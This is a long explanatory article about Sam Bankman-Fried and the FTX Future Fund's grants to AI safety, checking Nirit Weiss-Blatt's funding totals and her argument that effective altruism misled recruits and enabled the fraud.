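# Nirit Weiss-Blatt on FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism's funding of AI safety

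## What did Sam Bankman-Fried fund in AI safety, and what happened when FTX collapsed?

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. For most of 2022 he was one of the larger donors to AI safety, which is research and advocacy aimed at preventing disasters from advanced AI, including human extinction. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. People now cite his donations as evidence when they argue about who pays for public warnings that AI could end humanity.

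Nirit Weiss-Blatt is one of the people who press that argument hardest. She is a communication researcher with a doctorate, a former technology journalist in Israel, and a former research fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School. Her own biography lists a book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, and the "AI Panic" newsletter, which she started in September 2023. She has also written for the technology news site Techdirt since April 2021, recently publishing *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a hostile review of a documentary. She argues that the movement warning of extinction from AI did not grow from the grassroots, and that a few billionaires built it from the top down with their money. In a Techdirt article of 30 December 2024, she named them as "mainly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried". Moskovitz co-founded Facebook,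 and Tallinn co-founded Skype.

### Why an effective altruist would pay for AI safety

In her account, all three men backed effective altruism (EA), a movement that took that name around 2012 and tries to use money and careers to do the most good. One of its early doctrines was "earning to give", the idea that a young person may do more good by taking a highly paid job and giving much of the pay away than by becoming a teacher, a doctor or a social worker, as Kahn (2022) explains in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*. Bankman-Fried credited this doctrine with his decision to go into finance, and later into cryptocurrency.

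People who earn to give still have to choose which causes to fund, and many effective altruists started with global poverty. Bankman-Fried based much of his giving on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a top moral priority. Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, and Toby Ord, another philosopher close to its origins, had pushed the movement toward this view. They argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be far more of them. In their view, an event that wiped out humanity would destroy much more than the lives of everyone then alive, so even a small reduction in the chance of such an event could be worth a great deal.

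A made-up example shows why the argument has such strong appeal. If the future could hold a trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, which few ordinary charities could match for the same money. But nobody can measure such a small change in the odds of extinction, so funders have to rely heavily on judgement about which projects would achieve it.

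Effective altruists call dangers of this size existential risks, and they include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, large asteroids and an AI system that pursues goals humans did not intend. According to Kahn, AI got extra attention because the movement also thought very powerful AI might solve many of the world's other problems. Kahn gives this as the reason Bankman-Fried's philanthropy concentrated on AI safety. It is hard to know from outside how sincerely he held these beliefs.

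### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, part of the larger FTX Foundation. The fund announced its launch at the end of February 2022 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Bankman-Fried provided most of the foundation's money, and three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions.

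Nick Beckstead ran it. According to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*, he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded by Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, before becoming the FTX Foundation's chief executive in November 2021. The launch team also included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and, as an adviser, MacAskill. Avital Balwit had joined by the summer. They were central figures in effective altruism, and some of the largest grants went to organisations close to them. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, a philanthropic organisation that listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers.

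In its launch post, the fund committed to spending at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion that year. Kahn's newsletter slightly overstated this as up to $1 billion per year, though the post made no promise about later years.

By the end of June the FTX Future Fund had published its first progress report, which covered 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received the most awards, 76, but ranked third by money, with about $20 million, or 15 percent of the total. The fund put more into promoting effective altruism ($34 million) and into work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million).

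Bankman-Fried's money paid for these AI grants, but outsiders picked most of them. The fund was testing a method it called regranting, in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them propose recipients. Staff then screened each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI awards came through regranting and totaled about $11 million. Another 15, worth about $5 million, came from an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications and funded 4 percent of them. That leaves one AI award, of roughly $4 million, that the fund's own staff sourced.

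The awards themselves were a mixed lot:

- $5 million went to Ought, an organisation building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. The fund's rationale was that the work would help people supervise AI systems step by step.
- $1.5 million went to Cornell University for Lionel Levine, a mathematician, and his collaborators to work on the theory of alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.
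- Up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students.
- $50,000 went to prizes for a contest in detecting "trojans", hidden conditions under which a neural network suddenly changes its behaviour.

The fund also made many smaller payments to individuals, including more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students' summer research, mostly in AI safety. None of the awards in this list went to a lobbying or publicity campaign, but the fund did support some policy work. For example, it awarded $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for staff working on AI policy and skilled immigration.

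The total kept growing over the summer, and by 1 September the fund put it at $160 million, according to Kahn. For AI safety alone, the usual later figure is about $30 million, which appears in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 item from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on reporting by the *New York Times*. The fund's own June report gives only $20 million, so the higher figure depends on the newspaper's reporting. It is plausible because the fund kept making awards after June.

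### Money paid, money promised and the Anthropic shares

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* also reports that FTX and the people around it had "given or promised" more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, of which $500 million went to one company, Anthropic.

In 2022 Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, an AI developer started by people who had left OpenAI, which builds large models and studies how to keep them under control. The $500 million from his side bought shares, so it was an investment rather than a donation. In 2024 the managers of FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in two rounds, for about $884 million and about $452 million. The total was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and the proceeds went towards repaying creditors. Anthropic spent some of the $500 million on safety research, so the purchase did support the field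 in a sense. But adding it to the grants makes Bankman-Fried's philanthropy for AI safety look more than fifteen times larger than it was.

That leaves about $30 million in grants, but the public totals count grants awarded rather than paid. Kahn described the same $160 million as "awarded" on 14 November 2022 and as "pledged" a day later. According to a news report from that month, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it was unclear how much of the earlier $132 million the fund had distributed. AI safety researchers therefore probably received less than $30 million, though nobody has published how much less.

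The fund's grant list includes money that was never paid, so its total overstates what recipients got. In June 2022 the fund listed up to $250,000 for AI Impacts, a research group, to rerun a well-known survey of AI experts. The group at first thanked the fund for paying for the project. In an April 2023 Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that the group had since changed its acknowledgement. It now thanked the fund for its encouragement and explained that the money never came because of the bankruptcy.

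Outside AI safety, the investigative newsroom ProPublica had received the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation when it learned that the rest was on hold. Our World in Data appeared among the fund's recipients at $7.5 million, but it told Kahn that its trustees had turned the offer down after their own checks and that it had taken no money.

### The collapse

FTX collapsed within about ten days of a report that the news outlet CoinDesk published in early November 2022. The report described the ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them because it had already spent, invested, lent or given away much of the money. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses.

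The fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to Fortune (2022), the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, though some later accounts conflate the two dates. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. MacAskill, who also signed, said publicly that Bankman-Fried had deceived him. People immediately began to dispute whether effective altruism's own ideas had helped cause the fraud, and Weiss-Blatt later took a side.

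After the bankruptcy, grantees still waiting for money were unlikely to receive it, and those who had already been paid might have to give the money back. American bankruptcy law lets an estate sue to recover, or "claw back", what an insolvent company handed over in the two years before it filed, if the company got nothing of comparable value in return. A charitable gift fits that description almost by definition. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so every grant it paid fell inside the two-year window. A charity could face a claim even if it had done nothing wrong and had spent the money as agreed.

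Before the end of 2022, FTX's new management, under the restructuring specialist John J. Ray, announced a process for the "voluntary return of avoidable payments", as van der Merwe and Stafforini noted in their longtermist newsletter. By January 2023 it was trying to recoup Bankman-Fried's charitable gifts more widely, according to AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* (2023). Some grantees were trying to repay the money before anyone could order them to, according to the ABI's summary of a Reuters report.

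The best-known AI case concerned the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It had received $6.5 million of FTX money in 2022, more than a fifth of the reported $30 million if that total includes it. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn, while Bankman-Fried was on trial, the estate was examining whether it could get the money back, according to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*. The news came at a bad time for the center, which had just become famous for its warning. It had taken the grant before the fraud came to light.

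In November 2023 the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Weiss-Blatt says he stole $10 billion from customers and investors. In March 2024 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

On 12 June 2026, an appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentence and refused him a new trial (McGreevy, 2026, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid to overturn 25 year*). He had argued that he could have repaid FTX's customers in full. The judges held that this did not matter given the "robust" evidence of his part in the fraud, and they also upheld the forfeiture order, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. He applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction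 in FTX case* (2026).

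## How much of the AI safety money does Weiss-Blatt trace to FTX, and do her figures hold up?

In her Techdirt articles, Weiss-Blatt never gives a figure for FTX's share of AI safety money. She gives totals for the whole field and names Bankman-Fried among the funders, so readers have to work out his share, which is small. Her total roughly tripled between December 2023 and December 2024, mostly because she added a gift from another donor. Yet over the same year, Bankman-Fried went from a minor source in her account to one of three main ones.

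### A survey that FTX never paid for

In April 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote about "The AI Dilemma", a video lecture by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They relied on a survey in which, they said, half of more than 700 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Weiss-Blatt found in the data that 738 people had taken the survey but only 162 had answered the question about losing control of AI. Of those, 81 had put the probability at 10 percent or higher, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already pointed out.

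She then looked at who supported AI Impacts, the group behind the survey. She listed Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn. She also listed the FTX Future Fund and its unpaid $250,000, writing that Bankman-Fried "wanted to support this as well".

That goes a bit beyond the evidence. *FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list, records the award as a regrant, which means one of the fund's outside recommenders proposed it. Bankman-Fried may never have heard of the survey. She could have argued more convincingly that the promise mattered even without the money. AI Impacts seems to have gone ahead expecting to be paid, and the survey's headline number then appeared in opinion pieces in the *New York Times* and *Time*. It's hard to know whether AI Impacts would have run the survey without the promise.

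### The half-billion-dollar total

Weiss-Blatt gave her first large total in December 2023, when she wrote that effective altruism had funded the "AI existential risk" ecosystem with half a billion dollars since 2014. This was her name for the organisations working on or campaigning about that risk. She wrote that the money came "mainly from Open Philanthropy", with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the effective altruist grant-maker EA Funds.

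Weiss-Blatt added up grants from public records, using the funders' own websites and two databases that collect their grants, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. She counted only money for work on "reducing risks from advanced AI such as existential risks" and left out nearer-term problems such as bias, privacy, disinformation and lost jobs. This method is a sensible way to start, and anyone can repeat it.

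If FTX gave the usual figure of $30 million, its share of Weiss-Blatt's half a billion dollars was 6 percent. If it gave the $20 million listed in the fund's own June 2022 report, its share was 4 percent. She does not calculate a percentage in the article, but these fit her wording, which gives FTX a minor part.

Public records of FTX's funding are wrong in two ways. They include awards that were never paid, such as the AI Impacts grant, and money that recipients decided to return. The Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, said it believed the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return it, according to a statement that Longterm Wiki preserves.

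The records are also incomplete. The copied list has 112 entries, while the fund had counted 262 grants and investments by the end of June 2022. The list omits the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety received from FTX. The 30 or so entries that are plainly about AI safety add up to roughly $13 million, though some cases are a matter of judgement. Depending on the source, a careful person could put FTX's contribution at $13 million, $20 million or $30 million. None of these figures is more than about 6 percent of Weiss-Blatt's 2023 total.

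### How the total reached $1.6 billion

A year later her total was $1.6 billion, and most of the increase came from a single gift. In March 2024 Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported for Politico that Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given the $660 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a nonprofit with about two dozen employees that pushes for strict rules on AI, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt had still described FLI as getting nearly 90 percent of its funds from Elon Musk.

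She later raised her two totals for the field's funding from $500 million and $883 million to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In an undated post on X, which the bookmark page *Test Information Space* preserves, she explained that both had left out FLI's $665 million.

The $1.6 billion figure followed in Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article of 30 December 2024. In a footnote, she put Open Philanthropy's part at about $780 million, up from $735 million in her previous calculation, and FLI's crypto gift at $665 million. She may have reached the total by adding the extra $45 million for Open Philanthropy and FLI's $665 million to the $883 million summary, which gives $1.593 billion.

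She doesn't say what is left for everyone else, but it takes one subtraction:

| Source | Amount | Share of $1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $780 million | 49% |
| Crypto gift to FLI | $665 million | 42% |
| All other donors together | about $155 million | 10% |
| FTX, if it gave $30 million (part of the row above) | about $30 million | 2% |

The $155 million has to cover Tallinn, FTX, the Long-Term Future Fund and every smaller donor. It clearly leaves out the $500 million that Bankman-Fried's side paid for shares in Anthropic. It probably leaves out most of the Future Fund's other giving too, since the fund said its awards for all causes totaled $160 million, which is more than the entire $155 million.

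Weiss-Blatt counts Open Philanthropy's grants more broadly than FTX's, and treating them consistently would help her case. Her Open Philanthropy figure combines three programmes: risks from advanced AI, "Global Catastrophic Risks", and building the community of people who work on such risks. Only the first is purely about AI. If FTX's grants are counted as broadly, its $34 million for promoting effective altruism should probably be included, which brings its figure to about $64 million, or 4 percent. Counting all $160 million, including pandemic work, and increasing the total to match brings FTX's share to about 9 percent. That is about the highest share of the grants these figures allow, and it assumes that FTX paid every award.

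The total also combines grants with an endowment. Open Philanthropy awarded its $780 million to other organisations over many years, whereas Buterin's gift became an endowment that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) draws on, according to FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Much of it may still be unspent. Weiss-Blatt describes the whole $1.6 billion as coming "from the Effective Altruism movement", but FLI denies on the same page that it is affiliated with effective altruism. Tallinn has sat on FLI's board since its founding, so Weiss-Blatt has some reason to connect the two. Still, without FLI, her total would be about $935 million, and FTX's $30 million would be 3 percent of it.

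### Whether selling the Shiba Inu tokens made FTX a funder

FTX may be connected to the FLI gift, though not as the donor. In 2021, Buterin gave FLI tokens of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. He owned a huge number of them, and the coin's anonymous founder claimed to have given him half the supply at launch, according to Fortune (2021).

A holding of tokens that large is worth much less than its value at the quoted price, which comes from small trades. Someone who tries to sell a big part of the supply at once will run out of buyers and push the price down. When Buterin gave other Shiba Inu tokens to COVID-19 relief in India in May 2021, Fortune noted doubts about how much of that donation anyone could turn into cash. FLI had the same problem and needed someone who could sell a great many tokens without making the price collapse.

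In her December 2024 footnote, Weiss-Blatt wrote that FLI managed this "using FTX/Alameda Research". The claim is plausible, since crypto trading firms do this sort of work, but her footnote seems to be the only source for it.

Even if she is right, handling a sale doesn't make FTX a funder. When a stockbroker sells shares that someone gave to a charity, the gift still came from the donor. It would make little difference if Alameda had bought the tokens for itself, because it would have received something of value in return. FTX could be credited with part of the gift only if it had knowingly overpaid, which Weiss-Blatt doesn't suggest. She doesn't call FTX the donor, but her footnote names FTX and leaves out Buterin, so a reader could easily be misled about who gave the money.

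Weiss-Blatt puts the gift at $665 million, and Politico's figure was close to hers, but in March 2026 Buterin put it at roughly $500 million. The figures may differ because some are based on the tokens' value when FLI received them and others on the cash it got from selling them. The discrepancy matters mainly for judging FLI's wealth, since using Buterin's number lowers her total to a little over $1.4 billion but leaves FTX's share at about 2 percent.

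### Why Bankman-Fried is in the trio and Buterin is not

Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the main funders. Leaving out Buterin is odd, because by her own figures his gift was around 20 times the size of FTX's AI safety grants.

She most likely left Buterin out of the trio because she didn't yet know about the Shiba Inu money in 2023. She named the trio in the part of the December 2024 article that looks back at that year and describes a "follow the money" investigation. She would then have kept the list from the older total and added the gift in a footnote without revising the ranking. She may also have been thinking of regular donors who shared a philosophy, which would exclude Buterin because he made one enormous gift. In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute calls that gift "large and unconditional" and says that Buterin has no role in its decisions.

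She repeated the list later in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Timing can't explain this, because the essay quotes a newsletter from January 2025 and so can't be older than that. She called the trio the "biggest funders" of effective altruism and the related rationality movement, and held "this specific trio" responsible for "the proliferation of hundreds of organizations" devoted to existential risk from AI. She also mentioned FLI's crypto donation of more than half a billion dollars, but again didn't name Buterin.

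This claim is stronger than the one about money because it is about what caused the organisations to exist. It is at least arguable for Moskovitz, but the public record gives it little support for Bankman-Fried. Most of the AI grants listed in *FTX grants* went to university researchers, students, prizes and groups that already existed. Only one, $95,000 for Apart Research, was explicitly for creating a new AI safety organisation. The fund may have started others through awards it never published, but it would have needed a great many of them to deserve equal credit for "hundreds".

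By November 2025 the list had changed. A Fortune (2025) article about a political attack on AI safety groups summarised her research and named four main donors, with Buterin as the fourth. It put their combined giving at more than $1 billion, with Moskovitz's organisation by far the largest source. This version fits her numbers much better, although it still lists Bankman-Fried beside people who gave many times more.

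### The $400,000 for Rational Animations

Weiss-Blatt also connects Bankman-Fried to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes cartoons about AI risk and related ideas. In another footnote to the December 2024 article, she wrote that the channel got $4,265,355 from Open Philanthropy and that Bankman-Fried "planned to add $400,000".

Her Open Philanthropy figure is the exact sum of the amounts on the grant-maker's own pages. Open Philanthropy first recommended $285,000 in two grants, then $1,000,000 in May 2023. Its page *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs* lists another $2,980,355.

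One other record, Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), gives a lower figure for the last grant, $1,495,355. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, and its figure in euros is exactly half of Open Philanthropy's. Perhaps there was a second payment of the same size, or another donor covered the other half. Either way, Weiss-Blatt had a good source for her figure.

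The $400,000 also matches the Future Fund's public list, which has an award of that size for the channel's videos. The word "planned" is more doubtful. Weiss-Blatt wrote that Bankman-Fried planned to give the money "but was convicted", which suggests that the conviction stopped the payment. He was convicted in November 2023, a year after the fund ceased to exist, so only the bankruptcy could have stopped it. The award was also on the list by late July 2022, more than three months before the collapse, so the channel may have received some or all of the money by then, though the list doesn't show whether it did.

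### The best case for ranking him so high

Shares of a ten-year total are arguably the wrong way to measure Bankman-Fried's importance, because he was active for less than one year. It may be fairer to ask how much he mattered in 2022.

Bankman-Fried looks much bigger when measured by his rate of giving. If Open Philanthropy's $780 million covers roughly the decade from 2014, it averaged under $80 million a year. The Future Fund awarded $160 million across all its causes in about six months. Even its $30 million for AI safety, spread over the fund's short life, was about half of Open Philanthropy's average pace. The comparison overstates FTX's importance, because the average hides any growth in Open Philanthropy's giving by 2022 and FTX did not pay all it promised. But someone looking for AI safety funding in the summer of 2022 would have been right to see FTX as one of the most important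 places to ask.

An offer of funding can also persuade people to change careers or start projects before any money arrives. In the FTX Foundation's *Announcing the Future Fund*, the team wrote that it was "particularly keen to launch massively scalable projects". Its upper limit for 2022 was $1 billion, more than Open Philanthropy's total spending by Weiss-Blatt's count. The AI Impacts survey may be an example of this effect. Rational Animations might be another, because Open Philanthropy had given the channel only $285,000 when FTX awarded it $400,000.

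The Anthropic shares are the hardest part to classify. Adding their $500 million to both FTX's contribution and Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion total would raise FTX's share to about a quarter and put Bankman-Fried roughly level with Buterin. That would justify his place among the top three, but she would then have to count everyone else's investments in AI companies that say they care about safety, and her total would measure something different. Anthropic also builds powerful AI models, so it is strange to count an investment in it as money for a campaign to stop or restrict them.

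So it is reasonable to call Bankman-Fried a leading funder of AI safety in 2022. The claim that he was one of a trio that made the whole movement possible is much harder to defend, partly because other donors could replace much of what he had offered. Six months after FTX failed, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million for Rational Animations, two and a half times the Future Fund's award.

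## Does the fraud show that effective altruism cannot be trusted, as she argues?

Weiss-Blatt made her fullest case against trusting effective altruism on 29 April 2024, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. The article came out a month after Bankman-Fried's sentencing, but the fraud takes up only one paragraph near the top. Most of the rest consists of quotations from forums where effective altruists talk to one another. Put into steps, her argument is:

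1. Bankman-Fried built FTX to carry out what MacAskill had taught him, which was to earn to give.
2. Earning to give proved "susceptible" to the belief that the ends justify the means.
3. The movement also drew in donors and recruits with global poverty, while its core members cared most about existential risk from AI.
4. The founders planned this "from day one" to build the movement.
5. Effective altruism therefore doesn't deserve the credibility that its charity work brings it.

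The bait-and-switch would support her conclusion even if Bankman-Fried had never stolen anything. The fraud mainly makes the rest of her argument easier to believe, and she explains how the doctrine led to it in a single sentence, without quoting Bankman-Fried or anyone else. Critics were already complaining about the movement's marketing two months before FTX failed, when Salon (2022) argued that longtermists had chosen a mild public definition of their view because it put fewer people off.

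### Public-facing and core effective altruism

Weiss-Blatt took her framework from Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman analysed 4,836 texts that effective altruists and their organisations had put online, about a quarter of them from three forums. She had read those forums for four years without taking part. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

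Gleiberman found two versions of the movement described in the same words. Newcomers hear that "impartiality" means distance in space doesn't matter, so a child in Africa counts as much as a child next door. Core members also apply the idea to distance in time, which leads them to longtermism. Someone who accepts the first idea can move to the second in small steps, along what she calls a "credibility bridge". The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) called this kind of recruitment the funnel. In 2018 it was concentrating on turning committed members into people who would work full-time on the movement's priorities.

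Gleiberman calls the two versions the result of "a deliberate strategy". She also writes that she has "no doubt" that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good, which Weiss-Blatt leaves out.

Most of the forum quotations in Weiss-Blatt's article also appear in Gleiberman's paper, so the two works provide largely the same evidence. Gleiberman chose her quotations to illustrate a pattern and doesn't count how many people said the opposite, so it is important to check what the best-known ones meant in their original context.

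### The forum posts in context

Near the end of her article, Weiss-Blatt quotes MacAskill as writing in 2012 that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". Earlier she gives the full sentence, which begins with the condition that you take the arguments about existential risk seriously. He wrote it in a comment on his own fundraising post, *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. A reader had raised the worry that saving lives in poor countries does harm because the survivors eat factory-farmed animals. MacAskill answered that saving them was still good, and added the line about existential risk in brackets.

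He was open about the causes in the post. He described Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, as focused on poverty, and said it had moved $1.7 million to recommended development charities. The careers charity 80,000 Hours was open to any cause. In a survey of 26 of its members, 34 percent planned to give to reducing existential risk and 61 percent to reducing poverty. So the money Giving What We Can raised for the poor seems to have gone to them, and it's hard to see how those donors were tricked into funding a different cause.

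Recruits have a better complaint. MacAskill was frank with LessWrong readers, who were about the most receptive audience anywhere for talk of existential risk, but that doesn't prove he was equally frank with newspaper readers. He also told a reader who cared most about existential risk that a dollar given to 80,000 Hours would produce more than a dollar's worth of value for that cause alone. A student who had come to 80,000 Hours for advice on fighting malaria might have wanted to know that.

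Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, was blunter. In 2013 he wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for bringing people into "the actual plot". In 2015 he argued that only "sending money to Africa" could serve as the movement's public face. Weiss-Blatt joins these remarks into a single admission about what the movement was for. But Yudkowsky was giving his own view, and he isn't among the four people she names as launching CEA. Her version of the 2015 remark also drops a clause, which Gleiberman prints, ruling out animal charity as the public face too. Yudkowsky was asking which causes strangers would recognise as good, and AI wasn't the only one he excluded, though he still plainly wanted to use poverty relief to advertise something else.

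Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, wrote that existential risk "isn't the most useful public face for effective altruism". The line comes from the last paragraph of *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a long public defence of giving money to reduce existential risk, written in reply to a critical Vox article. His next sentence says that the movement has to welcome people with this interest and treat them with respect. Someone trying to hide the movement's interest in existential risk would be unlikely to publish such a defence. But a month later he wrote that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", which is much closer to what Weiss-Blatt alleges.

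The most damaging remark comes from a forum user called "utilitymonster", who told a high-school student in 2011 that the group about to become 80,000 Hours was right to talk in public about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Gleiberman withholds the person's name but describes them as an influential leader of Giving What We Can. She also reports that Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, presented himself to the press around 2010 and 2011 as focused on global poverty while he was writing about existential risk for his doctorate.

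Other effective altruists objected to this. The blogger Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 about people who wrote introductory articles about poverty but gave only to MIRI, and urged everyone to name the cause they thought best. A 2019 guide told local organisers to mention a range of causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel baited.

The history of the movement's largest funder also counts against the claim that the whole thing was planned from day one. Karnofsky (2014), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Yudkowsky in a published exchange that he had "no clue" how likely humans were to colonise the stars or how much that would be worth, but that he thought he could see how to do a lot of good in Africa. Two years later Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, made AI safety a priority, which looks like a change of mind. Even Alice Crary (2024), a philosopher and a severe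 critic of the movement, describes it as having lost its early focus on poverty and animals.

The posts show that several influential people wanted newcomers to hear about poverty first and AI later, and that some recruits felt tricked when they found out. Some members saw this as deceptive, while others saw it as a choice of emphasis and argued about it in public. None of the posts shows the founders agreeing to mislead anyone.

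### From earning to give to fraud

Bankman-Fried gave critics better material than Weiss-Blatt used. Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play, and he didn't rule out playing repeatedly.

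Each round of this game raises the expected value by 2 percent. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. Most people take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. MacAskill discussed the limits of expected value four months later on the same podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), so the problem was publicly known before FTX failed.

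The same reasoning applies to money. A second billion dollars adds little to the life of someone who spends it on himself, so he shouldn't risk the first billion to get it. A donor with enormous causes to fund can argue that the second billion would do almost as much good as the first, and that he should therefore take gambles an ordinary businessman would refuse. Bankman-Fried made this argument about his own career.

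But it only justifies gambling with your own money. To justify taking customers' deposits and lying about it, Bankman-Fried would also have to believe that dishonesty is acceptable whenever the expected benefit is large enough. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he did. She said he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total good they produce, and thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit with that view. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had reasons to help their case, but her testimony is still the most direct evidence for Weiss-Blatt's claim.

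In a 2024 essay for Wired, *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Leif Wenar suggested another way that effective altruism could have contributed to FTX's collapse. He argued that if you think every moment should go towards making money to give away, you will never spend time on "boring grown-up things like auditors and a chief financial officer". This explains FTX's chaos better than its dishonesty. Neglecting financial controls was also a bad way to maximise giving, since it helped to destroy the fortune Bankman-Fried meant to give away. Still, if effective altruism predictably makes ambitious young people reckless, that is a fair criticism of it.

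Some people in the movement accepted part of the blame. Moskovitz, its biggest donor, wrote in November 2022 that effective altruism had probably either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that both were bad. A commenter on a later forum post defending the movement, *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, wrote that the worry about longtermists doing harm was "now evidenced by a track record".

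Days after the collapse, MacAskill answered that anyone who had committed this fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. He pointed to earlier writing by its leaders. In *What We Owe the Future*, published that August, he had warned that calculations which excuse a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never right in practice. The movement's definition supports his answer less well. In *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill describes a project of using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible, "rather than a set of normative commitments". That definition doesn't include a rule against lying, though a member can add one. Early advice on earning to give had also asked people to accept some moral discomfort for the sake of the donations. According to Salon, effective altruists had endorsed working even for petrochemical companies on these grounds, but those jobs are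 legal and very different from stealing deposits.

In messages to a Vox reporter that November, Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, though he later said he had been misunderstood. If the messages were truthful, he used effective altruism more for publicity than as a guide to his actions.

Weiss-Blatt's word "susceptible" is about as strong as this evidence allows. Effective altruism's doctrine probably fed Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk and may have given him an excuse. One case can't show how often it would affect others the same way, and plenty of financiers have committed fraud without any such philosophy.

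### What effective altruism's leaders knew

After the collapse, Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its ties to FTX. Jason Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the work, wrote that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. At the trial, all three cooperating witnesses likewise said that only the three of them and Bankman-Fried had known.

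Effective Ventures chose and paid the investigators, and it published their conclusion without the evidence behind it, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The British regulator opened its own inquiry and in May 2024 reported no improper conduct by the trustees (Charity Commission, 2024). But it found that two of them had connections with the FTX Foundation, which had given the charity more than £3 million, and that it wasn't always clear which body they were acting for. The charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest. One of its leaders later wrote, in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, that the charity had made mistakes that hurt the community.

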